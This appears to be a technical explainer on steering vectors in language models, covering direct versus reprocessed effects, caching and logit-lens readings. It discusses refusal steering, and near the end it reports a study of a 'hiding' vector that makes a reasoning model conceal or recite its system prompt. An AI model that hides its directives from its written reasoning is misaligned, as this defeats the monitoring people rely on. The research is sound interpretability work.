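# Direct and Reprocessed Effects of Steering Vectors in Language Models

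## Background: what happens to a vector added inside a language model

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change the text it writes. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. Someone who wants more cheerful replies can record the model's internal state on cheerful text and on gloomy text, subtract the gloomy state from the cheerful one, and add the difference whenever the model answers a question. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as another way to adapt a trained model, alongside fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Steering is appealing partly because an operator can strengthen it, weaken it or switch it off between requests.

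Because of the model's architecture, a vector added inside a language model affects the output by two routes. It travels unchanged to the output stage, where it raises the scores of some words and lowers others. It also alters the input of every layer it passes on the way.

### From a prompt to the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Each new token becomes part of the input for later ones, so changing one early token can change the rest of the reply.

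Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, so each place in the sequence, or token position, has its own vector. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. They then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 model has 80.

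Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and no layer replaces it. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another by adding to it and reading from it. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which act one after the other:

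$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(m_\ell)).$$

The final state $h_L$, after $L$ layers, is the sum of the original embedding and everything the attention and MLP parts added. Anything in the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. It consists of many heads working in parallel. For a given position, each head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and copy information about France to "is". The head computes its weights from the residual stream by comparing a vector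 derived from the current position (the query) with vectors derived from the candidate positions (the keys). An added vector can therefore change both what a head copies and where it copies from.

The MLP processes each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each with an input direction and an output direction. A neuron takes the dot product of the current state with its input direction, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its output direction to the stream, scaled by the function's output. Ferrando and colleagues report that the input directions are commonly interpreted as pattern detectors. Because of the nonlinearity, the same added vector may activate a neuron in one sentence but not in another.

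The "norm" in the formulas is a rescaling step. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. The divisor grows with the vector's length, so the same added vector changes the result less when the original state is longer.

After the last layer the model applies one final normalisation and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary token. The result is a list of scores, the logits:

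$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L).$$

The logit of a token is thus the dot product of its row with the normalised final state, and it is large when the state points the way that row points. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}.$$

A logit bias adds a fixed amount to chosen tokens' logits in every context, but it can decide the next word in one prompt and do nothing visible in another. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance, "Sure" with a logit of 3 and "Sorry" with a logit of 1. The softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of 12%, and adding 3 to its logit raises that to 73%. If "Sorry" had started at −5, the same addition would have left it below 1%. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about steering at the last layer, where the addition is constant but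 its effect on the probabilities depends on the logits already there. An effect that varies between prompts is therefore not proof of anything more elaborate than a logit bias.

### The steering rule

Steering replaces the residual stream at the output of one layer with

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

The layer $\ell$ is the injection layer, $v$ is the steering vector, with as many entries as the residual stream, and the number $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ adds the vector in the opposite direction. The value of $\alpha$ means little without the length of $v$, since doubling $\alpha$ and halving the length of $v$ gives the same addition. A fair comparison between layers therefore has to equalise the lengths. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* before they try one direction after another at different layers.

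Layers up to and including $\ell$ compute the same outputs as they would without the added vector, at least until the altered output is fed back as input in the next round of generation. Layer $\ell+1$ is the first to receive $h'_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. Every layer above it receives a stream that contains $\alpha v$ plus any changes $\alpha v$ caused in the outputs of the layers in between. If the injection layer is the last one, the vector passes through only the final normalisation and the unembedding.

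The rule doesn't specify the token positions at which to add the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts an early method that adds it at a single position with a successor that adds it at every position during generation. Other methods add it to all the tokens of the user's request, before the model has written anything. The choice matters because attention carries a change at one position to later positions but never to earlier ones.

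### Where the vectors come from

The most common recipe is the difference of means. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes a pair of contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracts the model's state on one from its state on the other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over many pairs, which gives

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right),$$

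where $x_i^+$ is a prompt with the wanted property and $x_i^-$ its counterpart without it. The two sets of prompts need not come in pairs. The recipe yields one candidate for every layer and token position, and the researcher chooses among them, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets out.

Function vectors come from prompts that demonstrate a task by example, such as a list of words each followed by its opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) record each attention head's average output over such prompts, then run the model on prompts with scrambled answers and substitute those averages in, one head at a time. They keep the few heads whose substitution does most to restore the right answer (ten in GPT-J) and add up those heads' average outputs to get the function vector for that task.

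Researchers can also train a vector directly. Sinii and colleagues start with a vector of zeros at one layer, freeze the model's weights, and adjust the vector by gradient descent, with a reinforcement-learning objective that rewards correct solutions to math problems.

The last source is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) calls each direction an SAE feature and defines it as a column of the autoencoder's decoder matrix. To steer with one, a researcher looks for a feature that is active on examples of the wanted concept and adds it to the residual stream at some strength, as *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes.

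Methods for making steering vectors differ in what they select for. Means and SAE features summarise the model's activations on certain texts, without taking into account what later layers will do with the result. Arad and colleagues build on this distinction by separating features that mainly capture patterns in the input from features that mainly promote particular tokens in the output. Function vectors and trained vectors, by contrast, are selected for their effect on the answer, regardless of how the model produces that effect.

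### One word, two explanations

Chat models are trained to decline some requests, often with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". Suppose a researcher builds a difference-of-means vector from harmful and harmless requests. If the researcher adds it to the model's activations while a user asks how to kill the lights in a bedroom, the reply begins with "Sorry".

The vector may point along the row of the unembedding matrix for "Sorry". Adding it would then raise that one logit by roughly the same amount whatever the user asked, much as a logit bias would, and the rest of the refusal would follow because the model continues from its own first word. Alternatively, the vector may resemble what the lower layers write into the residual stream when a request is dangerous. The later layers would then carry out their normal computation for dangerous requests, which produces "Sorry".

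A vector can make a model refuse by directly favouring words of refusal or by making the request look harmful to later layers, and the first word of the reply is the same either way. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compute two vectors, each a difference of means. They take the candidate for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and the candidate for refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. To distinguish them, they append a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A vector that only favours words of refusal should favour "No", while one that makes a harmless request look harmful to later layers should push the answer towards "Certainly".

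Intermediate cases are possible. The later layers might convert the vector into a push on "Sorry" in every context, without anything that could be called a judgement about the request. Within a single pass, the vector can change such a judgement only if later layers respond to it, but their response does not show that the judgement changed. The explanations are also compatible, since one vector can do some of each.

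### What depends on the answer

Anyone who deploys the vector needs to know where else it will act. If it is a bias towards "Sorry", it should cause trouble wherever that word is a plausible choice, such as in a letter of condolence or dialogue for a quarrelling couple. A researcher could then guess the affected words in advance by multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix, a method known as the logit lens. If the vector instead makes later layers process requests as dangerous, a list of words will miss much of the damage. The model might summarise an innocent document in a tone of warning or misfile a customer's question as abuse, without apologising. Side effects may also arise because, as Ostermann and colleagues note, models often encode several concepts in overlapping directions, so pushing along one may affect the others.

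The best layer for adding a vector depends on how the vector works. If it only biases the output toward certain words, it needs no later layers, and adding it late would disturb the rest of the computation least. A vector that works by changing what later layers compute has to be added while enough of those layers remain, and in a form they respond to. Someone who tests a range of layers and keeps the one with the highest score may end up with either mechanism without knowing which.

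When a vector built from harmful and harmless requests makes a model refuse, the refusal alone doesn't show that the vector is the model's representation of harm, though this is the conclusion researchers most often want to draw. The vector may simply make the model more likely to say "Sorry". Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a vector is built from questions in which option C always stood for "expected" behaviour. If adding it makes the model choose C more often, the vector may represent expected behaviour, the letter C, or the third line of the list. Ostermann and colleagues likewise warn that changing what a model does can give a misleading sense of having understood its reasoning. A developer who mistook a "Sorry" vector for a harm vector might use it to screen incoming requests. The screen would then track how the model was about to phrase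 its reply, so it could miss dangerous requests that the model was about to accept.

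## The algebra of the two effects

Run a model twice on the same prompt, once with a steering vector and once without, and subtract one final residual stream from the other. The difference splits into the vector itself and whatever the later layers computed differently. Write $f_k(h_{k-1})$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, attention and MLP together. Without steering, the final state is

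$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} f_k(h_{k-1}).$$

Steering turns $h_\ell$ into $h_\ell + \alpha v$, so every later layer receives a changed input $h'_{k-1}$:

$$h'_L = h_\ell + \alpha v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} f_k(h'_{k-1}).$$

Subtracting gives

$$h'_L - h_L = \alpha v + r, \qquad r = \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left[f_k(h'_{k-1}) - f_k(h_{k-1})\right].$$

The term $\alpha v$ reaches the output stage unchanged, and $r$ is the sum of the changes in the later layers' outputs. This split is exact for any vector at any strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove the same identity, except that their term $R(\alpha)$ sums the later layers' whole outputs in the steered run rather than the changes. Those outputs aren't zero when $\alpha$ is zero, so $r$ equals $R(\alpha) - R(0)$.

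### From the final state to the logits

The final normalisation stands between this sum and the logits. Write $\sigma$ for the root mean square by which RMSNorm divides the state, and $\gamma$ for the vector of its learned constants. Folding both into the unembedding matrix gives

$$W = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma),$$

with $\sigma$ taken from the unsteered run. The unsteered logits are then $z = W h_L$, and the steered logits are

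$$z' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(z + \alpha W v + W r\right),$$

where $\sigma'$ is the root mean square of the steered final state. The direct effect is $\alpha W v$ and the reprocessed effect is $W r$. The factor $\sigma/\sigma'$ multiplies every logit alike. It works like the temperature setting of a sampling program: it makes the probabilities more even or more lopsided, and the top token stays on top.

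When the vector barely changes the length of the final state, $\sigma/\sigma'$ is close to one and the total effect is roughly the sum of the two parts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a similar simplification to trace logits back to individual attention heads. It replaces the derivative of the final normalisation with the identity matrix, on the grounds that the normalisation is close to a simple rescaling at each step in the RMSNorm models tested.

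### A worked example

A small example model has no normalisation, a residual stream with two entries, and a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". At the output, the first entry is the logit of "yes" and the second is the logit of "no". At the injection layer the state is $(1,1)$, and the steering vector is $v = (1,0)$ with strength 1. One neuron lies between the injection layer and the output. It computes $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$, where $x_1$ is the first entry of the stream, and adds $(0,3)$ times the result to the stream.

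| Case | Neuron adds | Final state | P("yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.50 |
| Direct effect alone, neuron frozen at its unsteered output | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.73 |
| Direct and reprocessed effects | (0, 3) | (2, 4) | 0.12 |
| Vector added after the neuron | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.73 |

The vector directly promotes "yes", as multiplying it by the unembedding shows. But it also pushes the neuron past its threshold, and the neuron's output promotes "no" three times as strongly, so the net effect is to make "no" more likely. Injecting the vector after the neuron, at the same strength, leaves only the direct effect and makes "yes" more likely.

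The two effects add in logits but not in probabilities. The direct effect alone raises P("yes") by 0.23. The reprocessed effect alone would give a final state of $(1,4)$ and lower P("yes") by 0.45. Together they lower it by 0.38, whereas adding the separate changes gives a fall of 0.22. Any report of the direct share of a steering effect therefore has to state whether the share is of the change in logits or in probability.

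### The first-order form

The vector $r$ depends on $v$ through every later layer, and in general the only way to find it is to run the model. For a small $\alpha v$, calculus gives an approximation. Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of layer $k$, the matrix of partial derivatives that specifies how much each entry of the layer's output changes per unit change in each entry of its input. A layer passes on its input plus its output, so it multiplies a small change by $I + J_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With two later layers, the vector becomes

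$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,v = v + J_1 v + J_2 v + J_2 J_1 v.$$

The terms $J_1 v$ and $J_2 v$ are each layer's response to the vector itself. The term $J_2 J_1 v$ is the upper layer's response to what the lower layer wrote because of the vector. With more layers the chains get longer. Collect every term except $v$ into $Mv$, and the change in the logits is

$$\Delta z \approx \alpha W (I + M)\,v = \underbrace{\alpha W v}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\alpha W M v}_{\text{reprocessed}}.$$

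*The Depth of Deception Steering* (Gupta, 2026), a theoretical manuscript without experiments, derives this form as groundwork for a test that removes the output-aligned part of a vector before steering with it. Gupta's $W$ also accounts, to first order, for the change in $\sigma$. It discards the part of the vector that points along the final state, because normalisation undoes a pure change of length. *CoRect* (2026) starts instead from the gradient of one token's logit and derives the same total, but writes $I + M$ as a single Jacobian, which includes both effects without separating them.

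$M$ is different for every prompt because the neurons' slopes and the attention weights depend on the state to which the vector is added. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes the Jacobian of a whole model, from input embeddings to output, and reports that its product with the input does not match the model's actual output. Freezing the nonlinear terms (the attention weights, MLP gates and normalisation divisors) at their values for one input gives matrices that reproduce the output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, but only at that input and not at nearby ones. The mismatch between the Jacobian product and the output is limited evidence against the first-order form, because a derivative is meant to predict a small change in the output, not the output itself. But it is a reason for caution about the Jacobian lens, which uses one average of such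 derivatives for all prompts.

### What the first-order form leaves out

According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the terms that the first-order form neglects scale with the square of the edit's length, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the error. Thresholds make the error worse, because the derivative at the unsteered state doesn't account for neurons that only the steered state activates. If the state in the worked example is changed to $(0.9, 1)$, the neuron is just below its threshold, so its slope is zero and $M$ is zero. The first-order form then predicts that $v$ will raise P("yes") to 0.71. But the vector carries the neuron over its threshold, the neuron adds $(0, 2.7)$, and P("yes") falls to 0.14.

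The form also treats $\sigma$ as fixed, which fails completely at high strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as $\alpha$ grows, the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)$, whatever the prompt. Each later layer normalises its input, so its output stays bounded, while $\alpha v$ keeps growing until it outweighs everything else in the stream. Every vector, including one that works by reprocessing at moderate strengths, therefore has a strength beyond which it produces nearly the same distribution over words for every prompt. The theorem doesn't give that strength.

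The first-order form also omits interactions. Steering can change both an attention head's weights and the vectors that those weights multiply (the values), and the product of these two changes is dropped. This may matter little for some vectors. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B while holding all attention weights at their unsteered values, and steering performance fell by only 8.83%. Later layers can also respond to one another's responses, and this may require the vector to stay in the stream throughout. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), subtracting the vector at a later layer abolished the effect unless that layer was late in the network. Finally, the direct and reprocessed effects share the divisor $\sigma'$, so a large $r$ also rescales the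 direct effect.

### Why the direct effect is a logit bias

Set $r$ to zero, ignore the change in $\sigma$, and write $b = \alpha W v$ for the direct effect. The ratio of the probabilities of any two tokens $t$ and $u$, their odds, becomes

$$\frac{p'_t}{p'_u} = \frac{e^{z_t + b_t}}{e^{z_u + b_u}} = \frac{p_t}{p_u}\,e^{\,b_t - b_u}.$$

The softmax denominators cancel in the odds of $t$ against $u$. Steering therefore multiplies these odds by $e^{b_t - b_u}$ in every context, just as adding fixed amounts to the two logits would.

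How far the probabilities move still depends on the prompt, as it did for "Sure" and "Sorry". If $b_t - b_u = 1$ and only these two tokens are possible, a probability of 50% for $t$ rises to 73%, but one of 1% rises only to 2.7%. The probability moves most when the two tokens were already about equally likely, so a constant bias looks selective because it changes the answers to those questions but not to others.

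In a real model, $W$ contains $1/\sigma$, and $\sigma$ varies with the prompt and the position, so $b$ is constant only up to scale. The order in which the vector favours words stays the same, because all entries of $b$ grow or shrink together. When $\sigma'$ differs much from $\sigma$, the factor $\sigma/\sigma'$ also moves all odds towards even or away from it.

A reprocessed effect has no such constraint. It can raise the odds of one token over another in one prompt and lower them in a second, which no logit bias can do. In the worked example, suppose another prompt gives the state $(0,0)$. P("yes") starts at 0.50 as before, but now the vector leaves the neuron at its threshold, so the neuron adds nothing and P("yes") rises to 0.73. With the state $(1,1)$, P("yes") fell from 0.50 to 0.12.

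Reversals of this kind seem to occur in practice. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tests vectors on 36 sets of two-option questions and describes some that help on average but do nothing, or have the opposite effect, on some samples. This is not in itself evidence against a logit bias, because if the wanted answer is A in some questions and B in others, a constant push towards the letter A will help when the answer is A and hurt when it is B. To rule out a bias, a researcher has to find the odds of the same two tokens moving in opposite directions, by more than a change in $\sigma$ could explain.

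### A model in which steering is only a logit bias

Taimeskhanov and colleagues study what strength does in a simplified model where the direct effect is the whole effect. Each training context $c$ has its own vector, which training can set freely, and one matrix turns that vector into logits. There are no layers in between and no normalisation. They build a difference-of-means vector from contexts that belong to a target concept and an equal number that don't. Since every step is linear, adding $\alpha v$ shifts the logits by $\alpha$ times the difference between the average logits of the two groups, and the steered probabilities are

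$$p'_w = \frac{p_w\,e^{\alpha g_w}}{\sum_u p_u\,e^{\alpha g_u}}.$$

$g_w$ is the average of $\log p(w \mid c)$ over the contexts with the concept, minus its average over the contexts without it. Steering thus multiplies each word's probability by a factor that depends on how typical the word is of the concept, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

The model leaves out everything that could produce a reprocessed effect. It also assumes that a concept is a set of tokens, that no token belongs to two concepts, that each context has only one concept, and that training has reproduced the frequencies in the data perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to well-defined sets of tokens. Honesty, for example, has no such set, so the model can't represent a vector that makes answers more honest without favouring particular words.

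A pure logit bias can make a word's probability rise and then fall as the steering strength $\alpha$ increases, so this pattern does not show that later layers contribute. Suppose three words have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, with $g$ equal to 0, 1 and 2. The middle word's probability rises from 9% to 32% at $\alpha = 2$, then falls to 6% at $\alpha = 5$, because the word with the highest $g$ now has nearly all the probability. The derivative of $p'_w$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $p'_w(g_w - \bar g)$, where $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ under the current probabilities. This average increases with $\alpha$, and each word's probability starts to fall once the average passes its own $g_w$. Only the words with the highest $g$ gain probability throughout, and those with the lowest lose it throughout.

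Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they steered real transformers towards concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. They tested eleven models, from a one-layer GPT to models with eight billion parameters. The similar shape is weak evidence that real steering vectors act as logit biases, since a reprocessed effect could follow a similar curve. The words that came to dominate are more informative. With steering at intermediate layers, they were generally not the words with the most extreme values of $g$, but with steering at the final layer they were. This fits the exact split, in which $r$ vanishes when no layers remain above the injection.

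### Where in the text the vector goes

The residual stream at position $i$ is a sum of terms written at position $i$, so a vector added at position $j$ appears unchanged in the final state at $j$ and nowhere else. Its direct effect reaches only the logits at $j$, which determine the token at $j+1$. Adding the vector at the last prompt token directly biases the first token of the reply. Adding it only at earlier prompt tokens has no direct effect on the reply and can change it only through attention.

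Let $S$ be the set of steered positions, and let $M_{ij}$ collect the derivatives of the final state at $i$ with respect to the injection-layer state at $j$, without the unchanged vector. To first order,

$$\Delta z_i \approx \alpha W_i\left(\mathbf{1}[i \in S]\,v + \sum_{j \in S,\; j \le i} M_{ij}\,v\right),$$

where $W_i$ uses the value of $\sigma$ at position $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[i \in S]$ is one if position $i$ is steered and zero otherwise. Gupta's $M$ holds earlier positions fixed, so it contains only the term with $j = i$. That is enough for a vector added at one position. Gupta's proposed experiment, however, adds the vector at every position after the prompt, and the terms for earlier positions then contribute as well.

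To save time, transformer inference programs cache the keys and values of every position they have processed, and later positions attend to these entries. Steering a position alters its cached entries in all layers above the injection layer, and they stay altered after the steering stops. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose among equally acceptable numbers, isolates this path with a one-time edit to an MLP's output rather than a steering vector. The researchers removed the edit once the model had processed the prompt, then gave the edited and unedited runs the same next token, the digit 1. One run then wrote 17 and the other 15. Swapping the cached values between the runs reproduced about 54% of the movement, and swapping the keys about 14%. Cheng and colleagues found a similar imbalance for refusal vectors. The most important connections in their steered models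 led into attention values, MLPs and the output stage, and almost none led into queries or keys.

The cached path can also be very weak. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models only at paragraph breaks and examined 789 answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens. About 1% of the tokens came right after a steered break, and steering changed their probabilities by a median ratio of 793. Steering could reach the remaining tokens only through the cache, and their probabilities changed very little. The two results may be compatible. Where every number is acceptable, several digits probably have similar logits, so a small change is enough to alter the choice. Most tokens in a reasoning passage probably don't have alternatives with such similar logits.

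Adding the vector at every position makes the terms accumulate, because each new position gets its own copy of $v$ and also attends to earlier positions that steering has already altered. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) gives this accumulation across layers and time steps as one reason ordinary steering is unstable and sensitive to its settings. Its method changes the cached keys and values only once, after the prompt. This intervention has no direct effect, because it adds nothing to the residual stream at the positions that produce the reply.

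### When a changed token becomes input

Both effects operate within a single pass of the model. A third route, the sampled-token route, operates between passes. Steering changes the probabilities, the sampling program draws a different token, and that token becomes part of the model's input. This may change every later logit, even if the operator has switched the steering off. The route doesn't require the model to reprocess the vector, so a bias towards "Sorry" alone can produce a full refusal.

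To separate this route from the other two, compare runs on identical text. Let $x$ be the text that the unsteered model writes and $x'$ the text that the steered model writes, and let $z(\cdot)$ and $z'(\cdot)$ be the logits without and with steering at a given position. Then

$$z'(x') - z(x) = \left[z'(x') - z(x')\right] + \left[z(x') - z(x)\right].$$

The difference $z'(x') - z(x')$ compares the steered and unsteered models on the same text, so it is the direct effect plus the reprocessed effect, including whatever attention carries over from earlier steered positions. The difference $z(x') - z(x)$ compares the unsteered model on two texts, so it isolates the sampled-token route. Comparing the steered and unsteered models on $x$ instead of $x'$ would be equally valid, but the sizes of the parts would usually differ.

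Cheng and colleagues use both versions. They feed the steered model's reply to the model with and without steering and compare the next-token predictions at each position, then do the same with the unsteered model's reply. Positions where both runs would choose the same token drop out of the analysis. The connections they identify therefore come from the direct and reprocessed effects, and a refusal's tendency to continue once it has begun does not inflate them.

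Studies that only look at finished text can't separate the two effects. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that brief steering affected the format of models' final answers even after a long stretch of reasoning. It leaves open whether a lasting internal state or the text produced under steering carries the effect forward. Giving the steered and unsteered runs identical text after steering ends would distinguish these possibilities, because the runs would then differ only in their cached keys and values.

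## Reading a steering vector as a list of words

The logit-lens reading of a steering vector sorts the entries of the direct effect $\alpha W v$ to show which words the vector pushes up at the output stage and which it pushes down. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 to read a model's intermediate states. Researchers now often apply it to steering vectors, partly because it takes only one matrix multiplication.

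### The procedure for a vector

For a state, the logit lens skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the output stage:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The result is the distribution over next tokens that the model would produce if every layer above $\ell$ added nothing, as the explainer *J-Space* (2026) describes it. A steering vector is a change to a state, so the arithmetic differs a little:

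1. Multiply each entry of $v$ by the matching learned constant in $\gamma$.
2. Multiply the result by $W_U$, which gives one number per token.
3. Divide by a value of $\sigma$ from ordinary runs of the model, and multiply by the strength $\alpha$. The numbers are now in logits.
4. Subtract the average over all tokens.
5. Sort, and print both ends of the list.

In models with LayerNorm, the researcher also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries before the first step. LayerNorm usually ends by adding a learned constant vector to both the steered and unsteered states. The constant cancels in their difference, so it doesn't belong in the reading. A tool that includes it mixes the same extra words into every list.

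Most logit-lens software is written for states and applies the whole final normalisation to any input. This erases a steering vector's length, because $\mathrm{norm}(v)$ and $\mathrm{norm}(10v)$ are the same. Suppose the software gives "Sorry" a score of 12 above the average token. If the root mean square of $\alpha v$ is a twentieth of $\sigma$, the actual increase is $12/20 = 0.6$ logits, which multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against an average token by 1.8. If it is a quarter of $\sigma$, the software prints the same list, but the increase is 3 logits and the odds rise twentyfold.

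Some tools also apply the softmax and report a figure such as 99% for "Sorry". That figure is a forecast of what steering will do only at infinite strength, the limit in the theorem of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, since the softmax divides it out. A positive number in the list therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the word becomes more likely. If a vector adds 2 to the logit of "Sorry" and 4 to the logits of all the other plausible words, "Sorry" becomes less likely. Step 4 removes the common shift by subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary, but that average is a crude reference because most tokens are implausible in any given sentence. For a particular prompt and a small push, the right reference is the average weighted by the model's current probabilities. The choice of reference can change the signs of the numbers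 but not their order.

The ranking of tokens can also mislead. Every vector, even a random one, has ten top-ranked tokens, and when these come from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, a reader who knows what the vector is supposed to do can often find one that seems to fit. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the expected words in advance and reporting their ranks, however low. They can also print the lists for a few random vectors of the same length next to the real one.

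Printing both the highest- and the lowest-scoring tokens matters because a difference-of-means vector is one average minus another, and the recognisable words may all come from the subtracted average. A vector can also produce refusals by lowering the score of "Sure" without raising the score of "Sorry". *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which reads directions with the Jacobian lens, reports both sets of tokens for this kind of comparison.

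### Concept words, and vectors that work in a second model

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, list the tokens closest to steering vectors for toxicity and for myopia, the preference for a quick reward over a larger, later one. In a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the tokens near the myopia vector from layer 14 include "straightforward" and "simple", and those near the sign-reversed vector from layer 26 include "wait", "delay" and "future". The tokens near the toxicity vector of GPT-2 Medium, an older and much smaller model, include several swear words, "SPONSORED" and "smugglers".

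These lists contain words that fit the concepts, but they are examples, with no count of how many vectors produce fitting lists. Each entry also covers only one direction. The later-layer myopia list is much easier to interpret than the earlier one, where "simple" is at best loosely related to impatience.

Lee and colleagues use the link between vectors and words to explain why a steering vector from one model can work in another. They sampled 20,000 tokens and compared the relative orientations of the tokens' vectors in models of different sizes that share a tokenizer. These orientations were very similar for most models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but less similar within Gemma 2. The large Llama 3 models use separate matrices to embed input tokens and to score output tokens (the unembedding), and only the unembedding rows had similar relative orientations.

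They then used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map $A$ from the unembedding rows of one model to those of another, and added $Av$ to the second model. The transferred vector usually had an effect similar to that of the second model's own vector. On Llama 3, they tested seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, using questions with two answer options in shuffled order. On GPT-2, they subtracted toxicity vectors while the models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

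The researchers fitted the map using only unembedding rows, without activations or behavioural data. If the map nearly preserves the angles between those rows, the transferred vector promotes roughly the same words as the original, so the direct effect should survive the transfer. Lee and colleagues give this as their intuition, since an unembedding row added at an early layer may still be in the residual stream at the end.

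The same result would follow if the effect came through later layers that respond similarly to word-aligned directions in both models. Lee and colleagues report that the alignment between models seems to persist through the hidden layers. The transfers therefore show that a vector's position relative to the vocabulary matters to its effect, but not which of the two routes produces that effect.

### What a word list leaves out

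The list covers only the direct effect, so it can be wrong about whether the vector promotes or suppresses a word, as it would be for "yes" in the worked example. The direct effect is the whole effect only at the last layer, as with the vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for that layer, which reads as "To".

Todd and colleagues tested whether the words decoded from a function vector account for its effect. They built a new vector that decoded to the same top-ranked words and tried it on the same task. Matching those words was not enough to make the new vector work, so the original also contained something the top words did not capture that helped the model perform the task.

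Even the complete list of scores doesn't show what later layers do in response to the vector. A researcher could almost always recover $v$ exactly from that list, because there are more tokens than entries in the residual stream, but would still need to study the later layers to learn how they respond.

Whether a steering vector can be read as words also depends on its layer. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, 2026) computed a "hiding" vector for each layer of MiniMax-M2.5, an open reasoning model with 62 layers. Each vector was the average difference in the model's activations between paired system prompts, the instructions an operator sets before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair told the model to keep its goal out of its written reasoning, and the other only stated the goal. From roughly layer 30 onward, the tokens closest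 to the vector concerned the system prompt and strict obedience to instructions, in English and Chinese. At earlier layers, the closest tokens made no coherent sense.

Shi and colleagues found the "System" tokens by steering in the vector's negative direction, away from hiding, so a list from the positive direction alone could have missed them. They interpreted the vector as "do not mention the system prompt", and steering supported this interpretation. At layer 44, steering in the positive direction made the model stop referring to its system prompt, and steering in the negative direction made it recite the prompt.

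Layer 44 is well inside the readable range. The experiment does not show whether vectors from before layer 30 would have steered the model just as well. An early vector's list can be unreadable because the vector works through later layers or because it is a poor vector, and the logit lens cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens treats a direction at layer 10 as if it meant the same thing at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises why this fails in early layers. The more layers separate two states, the more their statistics differ, and the readings favour certain tokens regardless of content. On some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the method fails entirely.

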